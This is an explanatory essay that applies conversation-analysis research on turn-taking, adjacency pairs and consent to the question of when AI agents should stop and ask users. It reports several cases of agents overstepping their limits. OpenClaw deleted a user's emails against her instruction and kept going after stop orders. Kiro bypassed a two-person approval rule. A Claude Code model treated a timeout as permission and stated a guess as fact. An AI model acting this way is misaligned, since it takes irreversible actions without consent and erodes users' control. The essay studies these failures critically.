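# Turn-Taking Norms from Conversation Analysis as a Guide to When AI Agents Should Hand Back Control

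## How people take turns, and what a turn is for an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, that carries out a task over many steps. At some point in every task, the agent has to stop and give control back to the person who set it. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday interaction, have worked for some fifty years on the related problem of how people in a conversation settle who speaks next, and when.

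A user asks an agent to book a venue for a team dinner of about 20 people on Friday. After comparing venues, the agent finds that the best one requires a non-refundable deposit, which the user never mentioned. The agent can pay and finish the booking, ask whether to pay, or stop and report what it has found. There is a case for each choice. Paying completes the booking the user asked for. Asking briefly interrupts the user, and may lose the venue if the user is in meetings all afternoon and another party books it. Reporting back keeps every option open but returns some of the work the user tried to delegate.

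Conversation analysis studies recordings of naturally occurring interaction to find the methods people use to coordinate it. The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Analysts transcribe the recordings in detail, including overlaps and the length of silences. They then look at how each person responds to what the other has just done, since a reply shows how the person replying understood the previous turn.

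The claims that come out of this work concern norms. Most people answer most questions, which could be just a habit. It is also a norm if others may call someone to account for failing to answer, with a reproach such as "I asked you a question". That example comes from *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024), a study by sociologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, including Stivers and Rossi. They looked for unreturned greetings, unanswered calls, refused requests and similar departures in more than 40 informal conversations in American English and Italian, plus some outside cases. People were less likely to reproach a departure when the other person explained it. They tended to let a first offence pass or reproach it weakly, and to reproach people who persisted more strongly. This pattern is hard to explain as habit alone, because people don't owe others an explanation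 for breaking a habit. The researchers gathered cases as they found them, so the study doesn't show how often people break these norms.

### The 1974 rules

Most work on turn-taking since 1974 starts from a model that Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson published that year in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. They began with fourteen facts that any account would have to fit. For example, people overwhelmingly talk one at a time, and overlaps are common but brief. Nobody fixes the order of speakers, the length of a turn or the length of the conversation in advance. People must therefore be settling these things as they go, one change of speaker at a time, whereas the rules of a formal debate lay down who speaks and for how long.

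The model has two components and a set of rules. The first component is the unit from which a speaker builds a turn. In English it can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Whatever its form, listeners can tell from the part they have heard roughly what it will take to finish it, which Sacks and his co-authors call projection. A speaker who gets a turn is initially entitled to one such unit. The point where the unit could be complete is called a transition-relevance place, and another person may properly begin there.

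The second component is the means of choosing the next speaker. Either the current speaker picks someone, or someone picks themselves. In one of the recordings a woman called Sara offers something to Ben and then to Bill, each by name, and each of them replies; Sara has selected them both, while her own turns are self-selected. The rules then run in a fixed order:

1. At the first transition-relevance place of a turn:
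   - (a) If the speaker has selected someone to go next, that person "has the right and is obliged" to speak, and nobody else has.
   - (b) If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
   - (c) If the speaker has selected nobody and nobody else starts, the speaker may continue, but need not.
2. If the speaker does continue, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and at every one after that until someone else takes over.

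Without this order, Sara could select Ben at the same moment as Bill selected himself, and two people would hold the same turn. The order also puts everyone under some time pressure. A speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do so before the first transition-relevance place, because from there on anybody may step in. A listener who wants to step in has to do so at that point, or the speaker may carry on. This leads to some overlap, as when two listeners race to be first, or when a listener comes in on the last syllable of a sentence and the speaker adds "dear" or "please".

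A speaker has the right to talk for only one unit at a time, so a turn becomes long only if the others allow it. People who want a longer turn, for example to tell a story, usually ask for it first ("guess what happened") and wait for a go-ahead.

Later researchers have tested the model on far larger collections. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, measured about 38 hours of English telephone calls. One person was talking 77% of the time, nobody 19.2%, and both at once 3.8%. About 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap, most often of around a tenth of a second. Of 200 overlaps they examined individually, 73% included a small token of attention or agreement, such as "yeah" or "mm hm", which is not an attempt to take the turn.

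An earlier team, whose work Levinson and Torreira discuss, concluded that people cannot be aiming for one speaker at a time with no gap and no overlap. The team found overlap in about 40% of the speaker changes in Dutch, English and Swedish dialogues, and fewer than 1% of changes came within 10 milliseconds of a perfect join. Levinson and Torreira reply that listeners do not notice a gap or an overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds, so no speaker could meet a 10-millisecond standard or would care about it. They also point out that when two people start talking over each other, one of them normally stops quickly, which would be odd if people did not mind overlap. Their reply about the measurements seems right, and their second point is the better evidence of a norm.

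### How closely people time it

Sacks and his colleagues drew their examples from English and could point only to scattered reports on other languages. Anthropologists had described cultures in which people leave long silences between turns or talk over each other freely. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) tested those descriptions in ten languages: Danish, Dutch, English, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Lao, the Mayan language Tzeltal, Yélî-Dnye from Papua New Guinea and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom from Namibia. Using video recordings of natural conversation, they measured the time from the end of a yes-or-no question to the start of the response, counting an overlap as a negative gap.

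The mean gap between question and response was 208 milliseconds across all the languages. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. English speakers averaged 236. In every language, the most common gap was between 0 and 200 milliseconds. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, responses in every language came faster when they confirmed what the question suggested, when they were given with a nod or another visible sign, and when the questioner was looking at the person answering. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that visitors hear a difference of a fraction of a second as a wholly different style of talk.

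Two checks suggest that results from yes-or-no questions also hold for turns in general. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports no statistically significant difference in timing between answers and a random sample of turn changes in Dutch. *Speaker-change offsets*, a 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, included every change of speaker in a large set of English telephone calls. It had some 2,000 times as many measurements and found a broadly similar distribution.

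The range of average gaps across human languages is probably wider than the 2009 study of ten languages suggests, but the general avoidance of long silences and long overlaps has held up well. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds over 62 cases. That is one and a half times the slowest average in the 2009 study, though *Expanded transition spaces*, which cites the figure, cautions that the methods differed. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

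The speed of human replies matters here because it implies that listeners keep track of where a turn could end. Planning even a single word takes more than 600 milliseconds, as Levinson and Torreira point out, so a person who answers after 200 must have begun preparing while the other was still talking. An agent doesn't need to reply that quickly.

Listeners also notice possible endings where they choose not to speak. Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, describe transition-relevance places as points where a listener may respond but doesn't have to. In their experiment, 118 participants listened to 55 recordings of a single speaker and said "hmm" or "yes" whenever they felt there was room for a response. By the researchers' threshold, 842 of the 5,195 positions after a word counted as transition-relevance places, about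 one in six, and nearly all of them fell inside the turn. In an ordinary recording of a conversation, we can hear where somebody took over but have little evidence of where somebody could have. Umair and de Ruiter see this as a problem for spoken dialogue systems, which still time their responses badly, because a model that learns from actual changes of speaker gets no direct evidence about the opportunities people passed up.

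The turn-taking rules determine only who may take the next turn. Conversation analysts use other concepts to describe what that person ought to do.

An adjacency pair is two linked actions by different people, such as a question and an answer, in which the first calls for the second. If the second does not come, people notice and may complain. Analysts call this conditional relevance.

A preferred response is the reply an action is structured to receive. An invitation, for example, is structured to receive an acceptance, whatever the inviter privately wants. People tend to give preferred responses promptly and plainly, and to delay or soften refusals.

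Repair is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Either party can start it. In one of the 1974 transcripts, for example, a woman doesn't catch a name and asks "Met whom?"

### What counts as a turn for an agent

Software engineers also use the word "turn", but for something much longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user sends a message. The harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the language model, combines that message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes it all to the model. The model then outputs either a request to use a tool or a message for the user. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message and no further tool request.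 The turn then ends and, in Bolin's words, "control returns to the user". The closing message often reports the result, but it can also be a question.

For an agent, a turn is everything it does between receiving a user message and returning control. In the venue case, the agent could run a search, read a dozen web pages, check availability at each restaurant and fill in a payment form in one turn. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex automatically replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version to let the agent continue.

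The turn continues if the model next produces a tool request and ends if it produces a plain message. A user who is watching can usually interrupt, but the agent does not need the user to consent, or even to stay silent, to continue.

This arrangement is lopsided compared with the 1974 rules. Neither Sacks and colleagues nor Bolin makes the comparison, so what follows is inference. Each time a tool returns a result, the agent could reasonably stop, so that moment is something like a transition-relevance place. The agent nearly always carries on, as rule 1c allows. Rule 1b, which lets a listener step in, barely operates because the user is often doing something else and doesn't see these moments. The user also can't predict when the turn will end, the way a listener can predict the end of a sentence. As with the listeners in Umair and de Ruiter's recordings, the chances that nobody took leave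 little trace. A log of messages between user and agent shows where the agent handed back control, but not where else it could have.

The user has arguably agreed to all this. A person who asks for a booking gives the agent something like the go-ahead that lets a storyteller hold the floor for several minutes. But a story's listeners are still in the room, nodding or frowning, and can stop the teller at the next sentence.

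The other difference is that an agent can act during its turn before the user has a chance to react. Conversation analysts would count handing over a hammer as a good response to "can you hand me the hammer?", but in conversation the other person normally gets a chance to react after each such action. Sacks and colleagues observed that people prefer to raise problems of hearing and understanding directly after the turn that caused them, which is usually soon enough in conversation. When a colleague says "so I'll pay the deposit, then", there is still time to object, but if an agent pays in the middle of its turn, the user can't object until the money has gone.

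### Ways of handing back

An agent that decides to stop still has to choose what kind of message to stop with. Bolin distinguishes only between answering the request and asking a follow-up question. A finer division helps with the venue:

| Way of handing back | In the venue example | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean this Friday or next?" | Supplying a detail that the request left open |
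| Request for confirmation | "The best venue wants a non-refundable deposit. Shall I pay it?" | Allowing or refusing one particular action |
| Progress report | "I have compared the venues. The best one wants a deposit, and I have not booked yet." | Working out whether to reply at all |
| Final report | "I have booked the venue and paid the deposit." | Checking the result |

A clarifying question and a request for confirmation both select the user as next speaker under rule 1a and make an answer due. The agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks information, and requests confirmation when it lacks authority. It may know the exact date, headcount and price and still have no authority to spend the money, and an answer to the question about Friday would not give it that authority.

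Neither kind of report contains a question. This does little harm after a final report, since the user doesn't need to reply. A progress report that ends the turn is riskier, because the user may assume that the agent is still working when it has stopped and will do nothing until a new message arrives. Two people could easily recover from this, because rule 1c lets the first speaker continue when nobody else starts. The loop that Bolin describes has no equivalent rule, so once the agent has sent its closing message, only the user can start the next turn.

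An agent can also keep the user informed without ending its turn. In Codex, the model uses a planning tool to update a list of steps as it works, so the user can check its progress. An approval prompt also lets the user make a decision during the turn, by blocking an action until the user accepts or rejects it. Codex's standing instructions tell the model when to ask for permission to run a command on the user's computer. They also describe a sandbox that limits what a command can reach, but it applies only to Codex's own command tool. Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own safeguards. If an agent built this way paid the venue through an outside payment tool, an approval prompt would appear only if the tool's maker had provided one. Otherwise, the model would have to judge for itself whether to stop and ask before paying the deposit.

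## Adjacency pairs and whose move comes next

An agent deciding whether to stop before paying the deposit needs a way to tell whose move comes next. People in conversation have one, and the case for using conversational norms starts there. On this view, an agent should stop when the next move belongs to the user and otherwise carry on. The findings about people come from published research, but applying them to agents is inference, and some of the steps are better supported than others.

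### What a first action makes due

Schegloff (1968), in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, examined the openings of roughly 500 telephone calls, most of them to or from the police. In all but one, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In the exception, an officer called the American Red Cross, someone picked up, and after a second of silence the officer said "Hello". To explain this call along with the others, Schegloff went back to them and concluded that a ringing phone is a summons, and that a summons makes an answer due. The person called normally answers by saying "hello". When nobody did, the officer summoned again, this time by voice, and got the reply "American Red Cross".

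This is an example of conditional relevance. In Schegloff's phrase, an answer that doesn't come is "officially absent", unlike the many other things that aren't happening at that moment. People draw conclusions from its absence, for example, that the other person is out, asleep or angry.

Someone who fails to answer can dispute which conclusion the other person draws from the silence, but not that it is fair to draw one. In Schegloff's example, one person asks "Are you mad at me?" and explains that they called and got no answer. The other replies that they didn't hear, which offers a different explanation but accepts that the silence needed one. Schegloff contrasts this with a husband whose wife takes his playing with his hair as a sign that he is thinking, where the husband can simply say that it doesn't mean anything.

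Summons and answer are one kind of adjacency pair. *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) lists five features that all such pairs share. A pair consists of two utterances, which are adjacent and come from different speakers. The first part comes before the second, and its type limits what can serve as the second, so a greeting calls for a greeting and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Under the paper's basic rule, a speaker who has produced a recognisable first part should stop at the first point where it could be complete, and the next speaker should then produce a matching second part.

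Adjacency pairs provide the strongest reason for an agent to sometimes hand back control. An agent that has asked "Shall I pay the deposit?" should not pay until the user has answered. The requirement that different speakers produce the two parts matters more for an agent than for a person, because a model can easily write out a question while working, reason that the user would surely say yes, and pay. It has then supplied both halves of the pair without the user deciding anything.

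### The venue booking as a sequence

Other turns can come between the two halves of a pair. In one of Schegloff's examples, someone asks "Have you seen Jim yet?" The other person asks whether Jim is in town, learns that he got in yesterday, and then says no, they haven't seen him. The exchange about whether Jim is in town is an insertion sequence. It delays the answer to the first question, but that answer is still due, and nobody has to ask the question again.

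An answer to a summons must come at once to count as one, but an answer to a question can come after a long silence or much other talk, as long as its content fits. Questions therefore suit agents, whose users may take hours to reply.

The venue booking has the same shape as the exchange about Jim. The user's request for a table for about 20 people on Friday is a first part, and it makes the booking due. The agent finds that there is a deposit and asks whether to pay it. Its question is a new first part inside the original pair, and the next move belongs to the user until they answer. The user says yes. The agent then pays, books and reports back, which completes the pair the user opened.

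Several practical consequences follow, all of them inferences from the structure:

- After the yes, the booking is due again straight away. An agent that thanks the user for confirming and asks whether it should now proceed has misread its own question as a fresh start.
- A no refuses the deposit. The request for a venue still stands, so the agent should go on to the next-best place and not treat the task as cancelled.
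- If the user replies "How much is it?", that is a further insertion. The agent should give the figure and then wait, because the user still hasn't decided about the deposit.
- If the user writes back about something else entirely, such as moving Monday's meeting, the question about the deposit stays open. The agent can deal with the meeting, but it cannot take the message as a yes.

In conversation, people keep track of what is pending without much effort. An agent built like Codex ends its turn when it asks the question, so the booking spans two of its turns. The pending request remains available to the model only if it is still in the text the model receives when the user replies, and automatic shortening of that text could remove it.

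### How a request shows who may decide

The rule about pairs requires an agent to wait after asking a question, but doesn't specify when it must ask one. An agent that never asked anything could therefore pay any deposit without breaking the rule. We need an account of rights to explain why the decision about the deposit belongs to the user, whether or not the agent raises it. Conversation analysts have found part of this account in how people word requests.

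Curl and Drew (2008), in *Contingency and Action*, compared two wordings of requests in British telephone calls. Callers to family and friends mostly used forms such as "can you" and "could you", while callers to a doctor's out-of-hours line more often began with "I wonder if". Further recordings suggested that speakers chose the form according to what they knew or expected might stand in the way of the request, rather than how formal the call was. Callers who say "can you" present the request as easy to grant, while those who say "I wonder if" allow for obstacles they can't see. When callers had to make the same request a second time, none used "I wonder if".

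Craven and Potter's *Directives* (2010) describes the two ideas behind this finding, entitlement and contingency. Entitlement is the speaker's displayed right to make the request, along with their grounds for expecting a yes. Contingency is whatever the request depends on from the recipient, such as their ability or willingness. Speakers who display more entitlement in their wording usually acknowledge less contingency.

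Craven and Potter then looked at plain imperatives in video recordings of 28 family meals in Britain. In one, a teenager tells a five-year-old to hold her tortilla with two hands, without referring to whether she can or wants to. After an imperative like this, the child is expected to comply, whereas a request has to be accepted before anyone acts on it. When a child resisted, parents usually became more directive. One mother began with "could you move along a little bit please" and ended by ordering her daughter to move her leg while moving it for her.

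Most instructions to agents are imperatives or close to it. "Book it" displays full entitlement, which is appropriate because the agent has no standing to refuse out of unwillingness. It also treats the booking as having no obstacles, which the deposit shows was wrong. The instruction covers the booking on terms the user knew or could reasonably expect. These might include a cancellation policy or a set menu, but probably not the loss of a large sum if the dinner falls through. If the agent has already reported the deposit when the user says "book it", the instruction covers the deposit too.

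The research on requests fits agents imperfectly here. In those studies, contingencies are mainly problems for the person being asked, who can protect their own interests by refusing. An agent has no money of its own, so any unexpected cost falls on the person who made the request. Even a high entitlement to direct the agent does not show that this person has agreed to pay.

The other two wordings leave the agent less room. "Could you look into it?" asks for an investigation, which the agent completes by reporting what it found. The limit comes from "look into", not from the politeness of "could you". Curl and Drew note that "can you" and "could you" have become the standard way to make a request, so "could you book it?" permits about as much as "book it" does. "What would you suggest?" asks only for a suggestion.

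| The user's words | What the agent may do | What is still the user's to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Book it" | Choose a venue within the request and book it | Any serious term the user has not heard about, such as the deposit |
| "Could you look into it?" | Search, compare and check availability | Whether to book at all, and where |
| "What would you suggest?" | Recommend a venue and give reasons | Whether to take up the suggestion |

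Users sometimes try to give the decision to the agent. Toerien (2026), in *It's your choice to make*, studied British neurology consultations in which doctor and patient each gave up the right to decide and tried to pass it to the other. A user who answers the question about the deposit with "what would you suggest?" may be doing this or may only want advice before choosing. It is safer to assume the user wants advice, so the agent can recommend paying and leave the question open. "Whatever you think best", however, does hand over the choice.

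### Announcing, proposing and deciding

Conversation analysts use the term deontic authority for the right to determine what people will do. Stevanovic (2013), in *Deontic Rights in Interaction*, studied it in fifteen video-recorded planning meetings between pastors and cantors (church musicians) of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Finland. These pairs suited the study because it is often unclear which of them makes the final decision on matters such as the opening hymn.

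In an article with Anssi Peräkylä that forms part of the study, Stevanovic distinguishes proposals from assertions about the future. A proposal, such as "we could take this hymn", implies that there is a decision to make and that it depends on the other person. An assertion, such as "we'll take this hymn", presents the matter as settled. The other person can reply with a word like "alright", which accepts both the plan and the speaker's right to settle it, or with "I see", which treats the plan as news without acknowledging that right.

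An agent faces the same choice of wording when it reaches the deposit. "I could book the first venue, but it requires a non-refundable deposit" is a proposal, while "I'm booking the first venue and paying the deposit" is an assertion, with which the agent claims a right the user never gave it. If the user is watching and types "I see", the agent still doesn't have a go-ahead.

Stevanovic also says that to approve a proposal, the person receiving it has to gain access to what it is about, agree with it, and commit to the action. If the participants drop the matter before all three happen, there is no decision. If the recipient goes along with the plan without access or agreement, only one party has made the decision. Users and agents don't need joint decisions in the full sense, because they don't share responsibility as colleagues running a church service do, but the access requirement still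 applies well to them. If an approval prompt asks only whether to allow a payment and doesn't mention that the money is non-refundable, a user can click to approve it without knowing what they are deciding.

An agent can't work out what it is permitted to do from grammar alone. Craven and Potter point out that imperatives are also used for offers and invitations, as in "have a pear". Stevanovic (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Deontic authority*, writes that no form of words is enough by itself to establish authority, which depends on other people accepting that a person has it in a particular domain. People with a great deal of authority can hint. A user who writes "maybe hold off on the payment for now?" has decided the matter as firmly as one who writes "stop", because it is the user's money. By the same reasoning, a "Pay now" button on a booking page has no authority over the user,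 even though it is worded as an imperative.

Wording is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. In Curl and Drew's medical recordings, some callers described problems that sounded serious without presenting them as serious. One such call concerned an 83-year-old who had kept down no food or drink for more than three days. A user may likewise give an agent a casual instruction about something that matters a great deal to them.

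### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, the autonomous agent OpenClaw acted without the approval that its user, Summer Yue, had explicitly required. Yue directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work, according to Fortune (2026). She was running the agent, which had recently become popular, on a Mac mini, and it had access to her email.

For some weeks Yue had tried the arrangement on what she called a toy inbox, and it had worked well. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent was archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then began deleting email from that inbox. Yue ordered it to stop, then again in different words. Krebs on Security (2026) described her screenshots as showing her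 "frantically pleading" with the agent by instant message. Her messages from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there. By then, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of messages.

When Yue asked the agent about it afterwards, it acknowledged that it had violated her instruction, apologised, and said it had saved a new rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" on her part.

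She said the real inbox was far larger than the toy one and had triggered compaction, the automatic shortening of the agent's text. Her original instruction was lost in the process. Another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive might be to blame. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

The news reports all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue* is more cautious than the press, saying that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her emails. The number of messages she lost is uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt the order of events, since she published them even though doing so somewhat hurt her own reputation.

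After Yue's request, the agent's next turn should have been a list of suggestions. Each suggestion would have been a proposal, and the next turn would have been Yue's, to decide on it. She had even said in advance that the decision was hers, which people seldom need to tell each other because asking for suggestions already implies it. The agent made the deletions without giving her the list or getting her decision.

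Schegloff observed that conditional relevance also works backwards. If someone calls out "Yes?" when nobody has spoken to them, others can tell that the person thought they heard their name, and may say "I didn't call you". The agent's deletions were like that "Yes?", because they responded to a go-ahead that nobody had given. People notice this mistake at once, and it does no harm. Yue twice did the equivalent of saying "I didn't call you", but the agent kept deleting.

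The mistake doesn't show that the agent lacked the norm. If Yue's explanation is right, the model no longer had the words that reserved the decision to her, and a person who had forgotten them might have made the same mistake. The archiving already under way may have made the problem worse, though this is conjecture, since an agent allowed to tidy several accounts could easily have treated one more inbox as part of the same job.

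The case supports a requirement on how agents are built. If an agent still needs the user's go-ahead, that condition needs to be stored where compaction can't remove it, or enforced by an approval prompt outside the model. Yue had no warning during the weeks of success on the toy inbox, because it was too small to produce enough text to trigger compaction.

### Whose decision, and how often to stop

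One objection to applying these norms to agents is that an agent following them would stop constantly. A long task has many points that resemble transition-relevance places, and an agent that returned control at every one would be useless.

The pair structure avoids this because, at nearly all of these hundreds of points, no response is due from the user. When the agent finishes reading a page, no question is open and it still has to complete the booking the user requested, so it should carry on. It should hand back control at the deposit, which requires a decision that the original request did not settle and that belongs to the user.

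Research on adjacency pairs gives much less help with how often the agent should ask. Suppose the user wants venues for ten dinners and each one asks for a deposit. The agent could ask about each deposit as it comes up, collect them and ask once at the end, or ask at the start how much it may commit without checking. All three respect the user's right to decide, and nothing in the research favours one over another, but they differ a good deal in how much they burden the user. emcawiki's entry *Deontic rights* explains that a person who makes a proposal claims a say in what will happen and also the right to impose the task of deciding on someone else. A user who delegated the dinners to have an afternoon free of decisions could object to the tenth question even though each of the ten was proper.

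The structure also doesn't require the agent to stop all work after asking a question. The rule that a speaker should stop after a question suits talk, where carrying on would get in the way of the answer. If an agent is designed to ask questions without pausing its work, it can hold back the payment and keep comparing other venues while it waits.

The most serious gap concerns irreversible actions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving deployed agents. What a person could do when something went wrong depended heavily on how much the agent completed between points of user involvement, which depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland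 China for about thirteen hours. The agent needed approval from colleagues as well as from the person who had set the task. Since the incidents come from public reports of harm or controversy, they can't show how often agents overstep.

Wang and colleagues point out that conversation analysts described ways of repairing a turn at talk, not an action already taken on someone's files or accounts. The concept of adjacency pairs also doesn't cover whether an action can be undone. Conditional relevance applies equally to a question about the date and a question about the deposit, although a wrong date may be easy to change and a paid deposit is not.

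## Preferred responses, silence and consent

Once an agent has asked whether to pay the deposit, it should wait for the user's answer, but it isn't always obvious what counts as an answer. The user may say nothing for an hour, or click "approve" without reading. Conversation analysts have studied how people accept and refuse things, and their findings are relevant to both cases.

### How people say yes and no

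People accept promptly but delay and soften refusals, as Harvey Sacks observed in a paper on the preference for agreement published in 1987, and Anita Pomerantz in a 1984 study of how people agree and disagree. People who refuse also tend to give reasons.

Two invitations from one telephone call are the standard illustration of how accepting differs from declining. Rose suggests that Bea come and see her some time, and Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has finished. Rose also invites her for coffee that morning. This time Bea takes a breath, says "well", calls the offer awfully sweet, says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

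People also react to the delay itself. In an example that both Sacks and Pomerantz used, someone asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the questioner asks "Nothing special?", and the other person says "No". The questioner seems to have taken the silence as a sign that the answer was no, and reworded the question so that "no" became the easy answer.

Felicia Roberts and colleagues tested this reaction in 2006 with simulated calls in which one person agrees to a request. The longer the gap before a reply such as "Sure!", the less willing listeners judged the speaker to be. A later experiment varied the gap in 100-millisecond steps, and the ratings dropped between 700 and 800 milliseconds.

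### How late a refusal comes

In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) checked the pattern against 185 recorded telephone calls. They collected 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions, and counted 123 as acceptances and 72 as refusals. They measured the time from the end of the first speaker's turn to the first word of the reply.

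The most common delay was about 250 milliseconds for acceptances and refusals alike, so an ordinary "no" comes as fast as an ordinary "yes". The wording of the reply made more difference:

| Type of reply | Example from the calls | Number | Most common delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | "What a good idea" | 87 | 275 ms |
| Hedged acceptance | "Yes, as far as I know?" | 36 | 500 ms |
| Ordinary refusal | "Uhm, no, I don't think so" | 54 | 325 ms |
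| Flat refusal | "No no no no" | 18 | 50 ms before the other person finished |

Most of the slowest replies were refusals. Kendrick and Torreira's percentages imply that 29 replies began after 700 milliseconds, of which 18 were refusals, nine were hedged acceptances and two were plain acceptances. Their remark that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions" is therefore too strong on this measure, although plain acceptances were rare.

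They also left out cases where the first speaker added something after a pause. In one, a man asks a friend whether he is going to drive in, waits half a second, and adds "Or not", and the friend says no. Excluding these cases makes the measurements cleaner but probably understates how often a silence comes before a refusal.

Wording was itself a useful cue. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 21% for replies that began without "well", "um" or an audible breath. Agents can still use this cue in typed replies, which lack the timing of speech.

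### What silence permits

The person who asked about the cook took silence as a sign of trouble and asked again rather than carrying on as if the answer were yes. By the same reasoning, an agent that gets no reply about the deposit does not have permission to pay it, because the answer is still due.

One could object that an absent user's silence has no conversational meaning. The telephone findings concern gaps of a second or two between people who are both listening. Text conversations have no shared timing, so a user who hasn't replied after a minute may be in a meeting or reading the venue's terms, and the agent usually can't tell which.

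The objection is right that a long silence in text doesn't foreshadow a refusal, so an agent would also be wrong to treat a minute without a reply as a no and drop the venue. But that doesn't justify going ahead. If the silence shows only that the user is away, the user hasn't decided anything, and the agent has the same authority it had before it asked.

People can agree in advance on what silence will mean. A user might write "if you don't hear from me by five, book it and pay the deposit". The consent then comes from that message, which the user wrote knowing about the deposit. An agent can't set up the same arrangement by announcing a deadline to someone who may never see it.

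### The 60-second timer in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets the model pause during a task and offer the user a choice of answers. The tool originally waited until the user replied. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, it waited 60 seconds and, if the user had not replied, returned a message telling the model to proceed.

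Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, quotes output from one of his own sessions. The first line was "No response after 60s — continued without an answer". The model then wrote, "The user stepped away. I'll proceed with best judgment." The tool's message was only that the user "may be away from keyboard", so the model had stated a possibility as fact.

Anthropic left the change out of its release notes. A user, Aleksey Nogin, reported it on the public issue tracker early on 2 July, and the report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented setting that controlled the delay. Version 2.1.199 came out that day, and none of the 24 items in its notes mentioned the timer. On 3 July, version 2.1.200 turned the timer off by default. Alders had Claude compile this timeline from public records, and he advises readers to check anything they rely on. Anthropic's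 *Week 27* (2026), a digest of that week's releases, supports the last event in the timeline, listing the reversal under "Other wins".

Many of the complaints came from people who were still at their computers. One user was looking up documentation on a second monitor in order to answer when Claude Code moved on. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is by a developer who was still weighing the options when the agent picked one, which happened three times in a day. The timer measured inactivity in the question box, which is a poor measure of absence, especially when the question is hard.

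Thariq, the Claude Code developer responsible for the change, explained in an online discussion of Alders's post that he had added the timer because many users told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He said feedback inside Anthropic had been good. He apologised, and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and in the release notes from the start. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though for some users it had become one.

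He was trying to solve a real problem. Several people in the discussion said they had left an agent to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. One commenter defended the timer as the right default because the tool asks questions rather than granting permissions, and users can correct a wrong choice afterwards.

Anthropic makes that distinction in its developer documentation, which treats a request to approve a tool separately from a clarifying question. But a model can ask for permission through either channel. For example, it can ask "Shall I pay the deposit?" as a multiple-choice question. If the user has already allowed the payment tool, no approval prompt will follow, so the multiple-choice question is the only check left.

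Another commenter pointed out that the tool's requests for authorisation, missing information and preferences shouldn't share one timeout, which seems the best diagnosis of what went wrong. If the agent asks which of two equally good rooms the user would like and gets no reply, it can reasonably pick one, provided the user can still change it, but it can't treat silence about the deposit as permission.

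The opt-in version is better but still needs care. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that the default is now "never" and that users can choose a limit such as 60 seconds or ten minutes. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project file can't impose it on a whole team. When time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. A user who turns the timer on has therefore agreed to a rule without seeing the questions it will apply to. For the deposit, the preselected option should be not to pay.

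### Timers in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex has had a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from the software company Aident, explains that the model can set a time limit on questions it asks in planning mode. If it does, Codex can choose an answer itself when the time is up, typically after 60 seconds. At the end of July 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off. Mercer suggests telling Codex not to set a limit and adding a small script that removes any limit the model still sets.

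*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) draws on public code changes to describe a different arrangement that OpenAI was testing in September. Codex can ask a question and keep working while it waits, and the user can answer several pending questions in any order or skip them. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the user opens the question or starts typing. This restores some of the shared sense of timing that text lacks, because opening the question shows that the user is there and thinking about it.

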